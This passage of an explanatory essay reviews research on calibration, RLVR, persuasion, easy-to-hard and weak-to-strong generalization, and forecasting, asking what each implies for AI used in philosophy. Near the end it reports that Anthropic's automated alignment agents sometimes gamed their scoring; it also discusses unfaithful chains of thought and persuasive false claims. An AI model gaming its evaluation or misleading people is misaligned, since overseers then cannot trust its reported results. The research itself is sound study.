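| Training | Gap on the training subject | Gap on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 37 | 46 |
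| RLCR on HotpotQA | 3 | 21 |
| None | 39 | 45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 26 | 49 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 10 | 25 |

The untrained model has two rows because the two experiments used different tests. RLVR reduced the gap on the subject the model was trained on, largely because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. On other subjects, accuracy rose much less and the gap grew. RLCR roughly halved the original gap on other subjects with little or no loss of accuracy, so some calibration carries over. But the remaining gap of 21 points is still large. With that gap, a model could report 80% confidence and be right 59% of the time.

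To be useful, a model's confidence also has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right half the time could close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by saying "50%" to everything, but that wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After RLCR on mathematics, a randomly chosen correct answer on other subjects had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the model's confidence would be only a slight guide to which of its answers to trust.

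Calculating these gaps requires an answer key, but another of Damani and colleagues' tests doesn't. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in answers that contradicted each other. The total should be at most 100%, but on unfamiliar subjects it was often higher, even after RLCR. A model that is 80% confident in one box on one attempt and 80% confident in two boxes on the next must be overconfident at least once. As with other consistency tests, though, a model could pass and still favour the wrong answer.

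### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent at problems they could already solve. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models, or in some cases the models that training started from, overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

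Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from about 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

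The base models' success is hard to explain by luck. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the code results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

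Other groups have reported that longer and better-controlled training lets a model solve a wider range of problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but as training continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. On difficult benchmarks, a model trained only on the hardest group of problems solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

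But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was out of reach. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solvable problems may therefore have been very rare successes that training made more common. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RLVR can do little more than this unless the model also gets solutions from elsewhere, for example by imitating a stronger model. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that the same process can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts. Mathematical training had widened that range for Qwen on BoxNet, but it narrowed it on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, the same training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma.

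I think this evidence rules out the claim that RLVR always narrows a model's range, but it gives us little idea what would happen in philosophy. Even if a base model produced a wider range of philosophical arguments than the trained model, someone would have to read hundreds of essays to find the good ones, and might not recognise them.

### Fewer phrasings or fewer ideas

Suppose a model writes 100 essays on Newcomb's problem. It could make the same argument in all of them, that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and word it differently each time. Or it could open every essay with the same sentence but give ten different arguments across the set. The second set has less variety of phrasing but more variety of ideas, which matters more to a philosopher looking for something new.

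*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that the usual measures of variety compare words and phrasings. These measures fall during training, but that doesn't show how much the range of ideas narrows. Some of the lost variety may also have been nonsense. Variety in wording and variety in ideas are connected, because a model writes one token at a time and an essay with a familiar opening is more likely to reach a familiar conclusion. Pass@k is closer to a measure of ideas, since rewording a failed solution doesn't make it succeed, but it requires answers that can be checked. The best evidence that ideas narrow too may be Ziheng Cheng and colleagues' finding that Qwen used a narrower mix of strategies after training, though a language model classified the strategies.

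### The case for an earlier checkpoint

The same post suggests that the best model for philosophy may be an intermediate *checkpoint*, a copy saved partway through training. Its author suspects that heavy RLVR narrows a model's range of ideas, makes it less likely to admit uncertainty and worsens its writing in ways that are hard to notice. If so, a developer could take a copy from before the heaviest RLVR, train it separately for conceptual work and give safety researchers access to it.

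The author offers this as a hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt it. RLVR also improves skills that philosophers need, such as checking steps and holding a long argument together. It may suppress unusual ideas without deleting them, in which case users could recover some by sampling many responses or asking for several candidate answers. Variety also falls during training on human preferences, so RLVR may not be the main cause. There may also be no earlier version free of RLVR's influence to return to, because developers mix different kinds of training, and even a copy that has had no reinforcement learning has probably been trained on text from models that have.

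To test the hypothesis, developers would save copies of a model before and after each major kind of training and ask each copy the same questions. Some questions would contain traps, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't) or which moral theory is correct. Trained philosophers would then grade each copy's best attempt out of many, mainly on whether it noticed any trap, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty, and less on its conclusion. The author knew of nobody who had built such an evaluation. Outsiders could start with open-weight families that include base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model.

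This could settle much of the matter, but only with further controls. A later copy has had more training of every kind, so a fair comparison would start from one checkpoint and give one copy RLVR and another an equal amount of some other training. The graders shouldn't know which copy wrote which answer, and they should grade typical attempts as well as the best ones. If the earlier copy's best attempts were better than the later copy's but its typical ones were worse, it would be good for generating ideas but poor for giving advice. That result would fit the author's suggestion to use different models to generate ideas and to criticise them. If the later copy did better on both, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for those models.

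### Persuasion without reliability

Graders in such a test would also have to avoid confusing a convincing essay with a good one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests how hard that is. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

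The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It sent nearly 300 words at a time with almost no delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners were also poor at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

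These are mostly correlations, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims without significantly improving their results. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments concerned politics, where a listener could in principle look up the facts, but a reader can't look up the answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a model's essays convince her 70% of the time when their conclusion is true and 50% of the time when it is false. If true and false conclusions are equally common, 58% of the conclusions she accepts are true. If the model then becomes a better writer and the rates rise to 90% and 85%, she accepts more conclusions, but only 51% of them are true.

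Training on human preferences could make a model worse at open questions, because people who can't spot a false claim may reward it as readily as a true one. According to the August post, Wei Dai worries that AI systems that are persuasive but weak at philosophy could derail philosophical progress. Philosophers are slow to correct one another's mistakes, and a model can write plausible essays much faster than they can find the flaws.

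## From easy questions to hard ones, and from near forecasts to distant ones

Since people can't reliably reward true answers to open questions, a developer might train a model only on questions that people can check, and hope the skill carries over to open ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026) consider this one of the two leading ways to train AI systems for research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The other is to improve the judging, for example by splitting a task into parts that people can assess. They warn that developers who take the first approach can't measure performance on the tasks they care about, so they must predict how far the skill will carry over.

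*Easy-to-hard generalization* is improvement on hard problems after training or supervision on easy ones only. Researchers study it using hard problems whose answers they know but withhold from training.

### Training on easy answers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college science questions, trivia and word problems. They sorted the questions by school grade, number of reasoning steps and several other measures of difficulty. They then tested a model on the hard questions after it had seen easy examples with answers, hard examples with answers, or no examples at all. Their main measure is

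supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

Suppose a model gets 50% of college questions right with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The easy examples recovered 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap. In the experiments, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, in some cases with only ten examples in the prompt. They recovered less when the jump in difficulty was very large. Eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade ones recovered 57%.

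Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model gained in its original training, and that this works about equally well at every level of difficulty. If so, the method depends on the model already having the right answer in some form. It's plausible that the model has it for college physics, where most of what it has read agrees, but less plausible for Newcomb's problem.

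One of their results does favour training on easy questions in philosophy. When 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers in the training data were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on the easy ones than on the hard ones. People also make more mistakes on hard philosophical questions, so a developer might do better to train on the cases everyone agrees about than to guess at the rest. But Hase and colleagues could only run their tests where people had reliable answers, and they caution that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

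### Training an evaluator on easy answers

It is often easier to judge a solution than to produce one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, therefore trained a second model to evaluate solutions. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to solve easy problems.
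2. Train an evaluator on easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.
3. Have the first model attempt hard problems, and use the evaluator's scores either to choose among its attempts or to reward it in further training.

The researchers added up the scores of all attempts that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three attempts give the answer 12 and each scores 0.2, while two attempts give 15 and each scores 0.9. A simple majority would pick 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.8 to 0.6. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the test problems right this way. Models of the same size that had also trained only on easy problems got at most 46% right with a simple majority of 256 attempts, though some of the difference may come from the larger number of attempts.

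The results of further training were less impressive on the hard problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Then rewards from the easy-trained evaluator, on problems of every level | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

The overall score rose by almost ten points, but most of that gain came from the easy problems. About half of the 500 test problems were hard, and the model's score on those rose by 2.7 points, or roughly seven more problems solved.

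Sun and colleagues found a clearer benefit in programming. They trained an evaluator only on introductory exercises and had it pick the best of 16 programs. The share of problems solved rose from 3.3% with one attempt to 10.7% at interview level, and from zero to 3% at competition level. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that reward models trained on mathematics with checkable answers can also be useful for judging answers that are harder to verify.

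In philosophy, an evaluator trained on short arguments might learn to spot a word that changes its meaning halfway through, or a conclusion that needs an unstated premise. Long arguments contain the same mistakes, spread over more text. But the evaluator would also have to score the premises, and its training on easy cases may not help much with that.

### Where the gains run out

Later studies found narrower limits. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, worked out how hard a question is for AI from the results of thousands of language models. They used a formula that examiners apply to school tests:

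chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten bins, from easiest to hardest, then trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on bins close to the one they had trained on. When the gap was wide, they often did worse than before training, whether they had trained on easier or harder questions. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at the easy ones.

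Human measures of difficulty hardly matched these estimates. In one mathematics dataset, the number of steps in a solution had almost no correlation (−0.08) with how hard the problem was for models. Earlier studies that relied on human ratings may therefore have tested smaller jumps in difficulty than they seemed to.

Kordi and colleagues disagree with Hase and colleagues less than it seems, because they made different comparisons. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one, while Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training. If hard training adds only one point, easy training can recover 80% of the gap by adding 0.8. Kordi and colleagues also adjusted every parameter over five passes through the data, which can damage skills that ten examples in a prompt would not affect. But their results suggest that a developer can't judge how big a jump in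 difficulty a model is making by reading the questions. Their formula also can't be used to place Newcomb's problem on the difficulty scale, because that would require knowing which models had answered it correctly.

The kind of difficulty matters too. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the two easiest levels of various problems, then tested it on harder ones. On zebra puzzles, accuracy at the next level rose by 53 points, almost as much as at the training levels. On geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training levels but only 8 at the next. On finding the greatest common factor of two numbers, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

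The model did worst on problems that needed a new approach. Suppose you want to count the five-letter strings that use only three letters, with no letter appearing more than four times. You could list the cases, but it is much quicker to take all 3⁵ = 243 strings and subtract the three that repeat one letter five times, which leaves 240. The researchers trained the model on problems where listing cases works, then tested it on problems where only a shortcut like this is practical. In most of these settings, its accuracy stayed near zero.

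Philosophers seem to need new approaches quite often. For example, someone had to think of applying the logical positivists' principle to itself, and nobody would have thought of that by checking more statements against the principle. The *OMEGA* result comes from a small model trained on 1,000 problems, and larger systems have since solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. So models can evidently find new approaches, but it is less clear that they learn to do so from easy problems.

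Some researchers have reported that training on easy problems can even hinder learning on hard ones. *POPE* (2026) describes a model trained on 256 hard problems and 256 easier ones. At first it improved faster on the hard problems than a model trained on those alone, but it soon levelled off and ended up solving fewer of them. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on easy problems reduced the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, while training on hard problems raised it. However, during long training on hard problems, the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones.

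Other results are more encouraging. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that three small models trained with a small amount of easy labelled data improved by 3.5% to 12.1% in mathematics, and also improved in science. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned from primary-school word problems scored within two points of models that learned from very hard mathematics. But a stronger model guided their attempts in both cases, so they didn't learn from the easy problems alone. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) had more success with hard problems by first rewriting them in easier forms, which gave the model some correct attempts to learn from.

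Being hard to solve is also different from being hard to verify. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems with hard-to-verify answers, using a language model as the judge, scored 43.4%. The same method scored 41.2% with easy-to-verify answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scored 39.6% with them. If developers can get better results by training on answers that are hard to check, they need to rely less on generalization from easy-to-check ones. However, even the hard-to-verify problems had correct answers to compare the results with.

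### How errors add up over a long argument

Hard problems are often hard because they are long. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only 36% of the time. A test with one-step questions would make these two models look almost equally good.

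In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found that real chains can be worse than this. They joined primary-school word problems so that each answer became a number in the next question. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty is saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, then gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. If the model had said that Weng made $12, an error of $2, Betty would have needed $15 and James would have written 3,120 pages, three times the correct answer.

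The model they tested got 83% of single problems right. Independent errors would put it at 69% for chains of two problems and 57% for chains of three, but it managed 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues infer that long reasoning takes extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. They write the chance that the reasoning is still correct after step *j* as

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where *p* is the chance of getting a single problem right and σⱼ is the chance that the model also handles the demands of a chain of that length. If σⱼ falls as chains get longer, accuracy can collapse even when *p* is close to 1.

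Models can learn some of this skill. Further training on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two from 35% to only 39%, but training that started with single problems and worked up to chains of five raised it to 59%. That training also raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8% and improved results on competition problems that weren't built as chains. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at greater length from short problems, if someone can check the final answer.

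In mathematics, a checker can also stop errors from accumulating. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right, and a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes in time for the model to correct them. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of getting through twenty steps without an error rises from 36% to about 90%. Without a checker, the model has to find its own mistakes, and it may reject steps that were correct. Sun, Hu and colleagues examined the wrong answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to their easiest problems, and found that in about 38% of cases it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

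A philosopher can check whether each step of a twenty-step argument follows, and so can the proof assistant Lean if someone formalises the argument. This check doesn't catch false premises, so errors in the premises still accumulate.

### Forecasting, where the check comes late

Forecasting falls between mathematics and philosophy in how easily its answers can be checked. Nobody can check today whether a government will fall next year, but people will agree on the answer once the year is over.

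The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which also formed part of Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence. It is the average of

(q − o)²

where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score is

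p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is smallest when q = p, so she does best by giving the probability she believes.

Squaring is essential here because without it she could lower her average penalty by exaggerating. Suppose the penalty were the distance between *q* and *o*, and she thought an event had a 70% chance. Her average penalty would be 0.42 if she said 70%, but only 0.30 if she said 100%.

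AI systems have improved quickly by this measure. In 2024 a system built by Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.179 on questions from forecasting platforms, against 0.149 for the human crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison, ForecastBench, includes *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, after scores were adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best language model averaged 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

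The forecasting platform Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems compete. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, and an AI has since won one of the Cups. Finishing first among hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill. The scoring also favours forecasting early and continuing to update, which is easier for a program than for a person with limited time. Still, the top human forecasters compete in these Cups, so the win is strong evidence that AI can forecast well over a few weeks or months.

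There is much less evidence about longer-range forecasts, even those made by people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the forecasts were often no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Tetlock later said that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

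Tetlock and colleagues returned to the question in 2023, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-changing matters over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As the forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage at shorter ranges. This is some evidence that success at shorter range predicts success at longer range within the same subject, although it comes from only two topics.

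### Finnveden's ladder

If short-range success is a guide, people could use the many forecasts they can check soon to improve those they can't. Lukas Finnveden described how in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). His proposal has three levels:

1. **Days.** Some models write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the paper and mark the forecasts. This yields enough data for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.
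2. **One to twelve months.** There are too few results to learn such rules, but enough to compare ways of reasoning. Developers tell different systems to use different strategies, verify that they do, and find out which strategies forecast best.
3. **More than a year.** There are no results to train on, so people have to judge the forecasts themselves. They use the second level as a "lab" to learn which kinds of argument deserve their trust.

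Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons from the second level. A good lesson would be "arguments from analogy tend to work badly," rather than a 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for reasons nobody can explain.

Suppose a government has a 2% chance of losing power in any given month. A model that always predicts no change will be right 98% of the time about next month. Over ten years, the government has only a 9% chance of staying in power (0.98¹²⁰), so the same prediction will be wrong 91% of the time. Someone who knows that the model always predicts no change can see that it won't work over a decade. But if that rule is hidden in a prompt that nobody understands, people may well trust the model's ten-year forecasts.

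The second level also needs a lot of data. Suppose one strategy has an average Brier score of 0.16 and another 0.18, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 0.02 gap would reach two standard errors after about 400 questions, when the standard error is 0.2 ÷ √400 = 0.01. AI systems can generate and answer 400 questions about the next three months, though a single war or recession could affect many of them at once. People have recorded far fewer ten-year forecasts than that.

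Developers might be able to check a model's long-range forecasts immediately by training it only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and asking it about events since then. Finnveden notes that excluding later text is surprisingly difficult, because it is hard to tell when someone wrote or last updated a web page, and a single article with later additions can reveal the answer.

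He also proposes testing how easily a model could fool people. Researchers would instruct it to give subtly misleading advice on medium-range questions and see whether people noticed. If people ended up making terrible forecasts, a dishonest model could presumably mislead them about the distant future too.

The biggest practical problem is probably verifying that a model uses the strategy it appears to use. The experiments on chains of thought showed that a model can write one kind of reasoning and reach its answer in another way. Researchers might then credit analogies for forecasts that came from something else, and apply that false conclusion at the third level.

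In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden suggests extending the same approach to areas without any ground truth, including many parts of philosophy. He is optimistic that strategies that work on questions with known answers would help there. He also recognizes that people can go wrong without noticing. He has opinions about which ways of deliberating about ethics are trustworthy, but doesn't assume that someone whose thinking had already gone wrong would share them.

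### Whether philosophy is on the same scale

How far such lessons can reach depends on whether philosophical questions are simply harder than the ones people can check, or different in kind.

One argument tries to show that a billion people having a mild headache for an hour is worse than one person's death. It first compares the death with ten people suffering something slightly less bad, such as permanent paralysis. Most people would say the ten cases of paralysis are worse. The argument then compares those with a hundred people suffering something a little milder, and so on, until the ninth step reaches a billion people with a headache. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, the headaches are worse than the death.

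Much of the work in assessing this argument is on the same scale as the tasks in the experiments above. A model has to remember what each step established, notice if "worse" changes meaning between steps, and see that the argument assumes that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, which some philosophers deny. Someone could train a model on arguments of two or three steps that contain deliberate mistakes, then test whether it finds similar mistakes in arguments of twenty steps. The results on chained problems suggest that this might work quite well.

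But suppose the model finds no mistake. Maria, who has followed every step, is 95% sure of each of the nine comparisons and accepts that "worse than" carries over. The chance that at least one comparison is wrong is at most 9 × 5% = 45%, so she should be at least 55% confident that the headaches are worse. The figure would be 63% if the comparisons were independent, and it could be as high as 95%, because all nine rest on much the same idea and may be right or wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues expect both AI systems and people to have trouble combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions, as Maria must here.

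Yet Maria is also 90% sure that no number of mild headaches could be worse than a death. She can't consistently hold all of these opinions. She could resolve the inconsistency by becoming less sure of some of the comparisons or by accepting the conclusion, but becoming better at long arguments wouldn't help her decide which to do.

Two evaluators can agree on every easy moral question they were trained on and still disagree on a hard one. People agree that ten deaths are worse than one, that a death is worse than a headache, and that two headaches are worse than one. Suppose a developer trains two evaluators on thousands of such cases. One learns to add up all the suffering. The other learns to compare the worst harm to any one person first, and to count people only when that is equal. Both get every training question right. But when they compare a billion headaches with one death, the first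 may well rate the headaches as worse, while the second will rate the death as worse.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. A model can learn a rule that works for every easy problem in its training but fails on harder ones, as *OMEGA* and Kordi and colleagues often found. They could detect these failures because they had the answers to the hard problems. A forecaster who relies too much on things staying the same will also find out eventually, even if it takes ten years. The developer with the two evaluators would know that they disagreed, but couldn't learn which to trust from more training questions of the kind that both already answer correctly.

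## Learning from judges who are weaker than the model

The developer with the two evaluators could also ask philosophers to label the hard cases. Some of their labels would be wrong, but a capable model might still learn from them and become more accurate than the philosophers. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. Sun, Yu and colleagues' evaluator learned from correct labels on easy problems, whereas this model would learn from labels on the hard questions, with the mistakes left in.

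### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The team, at OpenAI, had no such models to test, so they let a small model stand in for the people:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
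3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its judge, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the judge's mistakes.

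The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of using a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with very weak judges, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest judges, over 40% in some cases when judge and student were close in size | Recovery fell |
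| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students nearly always beat their judges, which is surprising because training rewarded them for copying those judges. The result for preferences is the most discouraging for philosophy, because grading an essay is more like comparing two responses than solving a chess puzzle. Some of the language tests covered ethics, such as whether an excuse is valid, but each had an answer key.

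Burns and colleagues improved recovery by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the judge. With the smallest judge and the largest student, typical recovery on the language tests rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This works if the student's own first guess is usually better than the judge's label. If a base model leans towards one box merely because of what happened to be in its training data, the same term would strengthen that leaning.

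### Why a student can beat its judge

Burns and colleagues explain their results much as Hase and colleagues explained theirs: the labels draw out what the student already knows. For example, a beginner in Italian might mark translations as right or wrong and be correct 70% of the time. A fluent speaker who sees the marks will soon work out what the beginner is trying to do, and can then do it better using the Italian she already knew. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also stresses that it matters whether the strong model already knows the answer.

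Knowledge that people have already written down might be easier to draw out, since the student has read it. To check this, Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with image models that had never seen a label of any kind. The judge classified 56.6% of photographs correctly, and the best student classified 64.2% correctly. The student's ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between the judge and that ceiling. A student can therefore also use knowledge that nobody gave it explicitly, at least about what is in a photograph.

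The student must also have trouble copying the judge's mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a very crude judge that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. This rule mislabels a review that calls a film an incredible waste of two hours, but it correctly labels many similar reviews, such as one that calls the film a horrible waste of an evening. A student that treats similar reviews alike can't copy the mistake without also misjudging those.

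Among the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule was wrong about 11% of the time and the student only about 4%. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong about 33% of the time and the student about 35%. The theory predicted this difference. Lang and colleagues found that mislabelled reviews had correctly labelled neighbours much less often among the positive reviews. A student that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly, so it would have gained nothing in either case.

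Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large the gain must be under certain assumptions:

student's error ≤ judge's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared distance from the truth, and misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the judge's labels. Suppose a philosopher given the disease puzzle from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments rates the certain programme 8 out of 10 when told that it saves 200 people, and 4 when told that 400 die, and that the correct rating is 5 both times. Her error is (3² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 5. A student that recognises the two descriptions as equivalent must give them the same rating, and 6 fits her labels best. The misfit is then (2² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 4, and the student's error is 1, which equals the philosopher's error minus the misfit.

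If she had answered 8 both times, the student would have answered 8 as well, and the misfit would have been zero even though the student was as wrong as she was.

The proof assumes that the student is able to give the correct answers. Suppose the two cases did deserve different ratings, and she had correctly given them 8 and 4. A student that treats them alike would again answer 6 to both. The misfit would still be 4, but her labels had no error, while the student's answers would have an error of 4. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result from numerical ratings to classification, using other measures of distance.

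### When the student inherits the mistakes

Which questions a judge gets wrong can matter more than how often it is wrong. Burns and colleagues trained a student model on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had mistakes in different places. The student was much more accurate than the labels when the mistakes were scattered at random, but barely improved on them when the mistakes were arranged so that it could reproduce the labels exactly.

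They also tried adding the judge's verdict to the text of every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Recovery on the language tests fell from about 20% to almost nothing, and from about 80% to about 5% even with the reward for confidence.

Longer training can make the student copy more of the judge's mistakes. On the preference task, large students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language tests, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and adds that the judge needs to be accurate and well calibrated on new cases.

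Judges also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs distorted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student model trained on those labels ended up less accurate than the judge. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure with data on gene activity, where a larger model didn't help when the relationship between the data and the labels changed over time.

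To compensate for weak judges, Jeon and colleagues use several and learn how much weight to give each one. They first train the student on examples where all the judges agree, then update the weights and the student together. This method beat the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task, and the most accurate judge usually received the most weight. But if every judge made the same mistake, the student would learn it early in training.

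In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents' search for a better method also depended on correct labels, because they had access to an evaluation server that needed those labels to compute recovery scores. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't expected. The company suggests that a general solution would help with problems whose outcomes nobody can grade, but researchers could only confirm that a solution was general on problems they can grade.

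### Philosophers as the judges

A model trained on philosophers' verdicts would probably filter out some of their mistakes. Careless slips are close to random, so one philosopher is unlikely to repeat another's. The effects of order and wording are more systematic, but a model that treats equivalent cases alike should average out much of them, as in the disease example.

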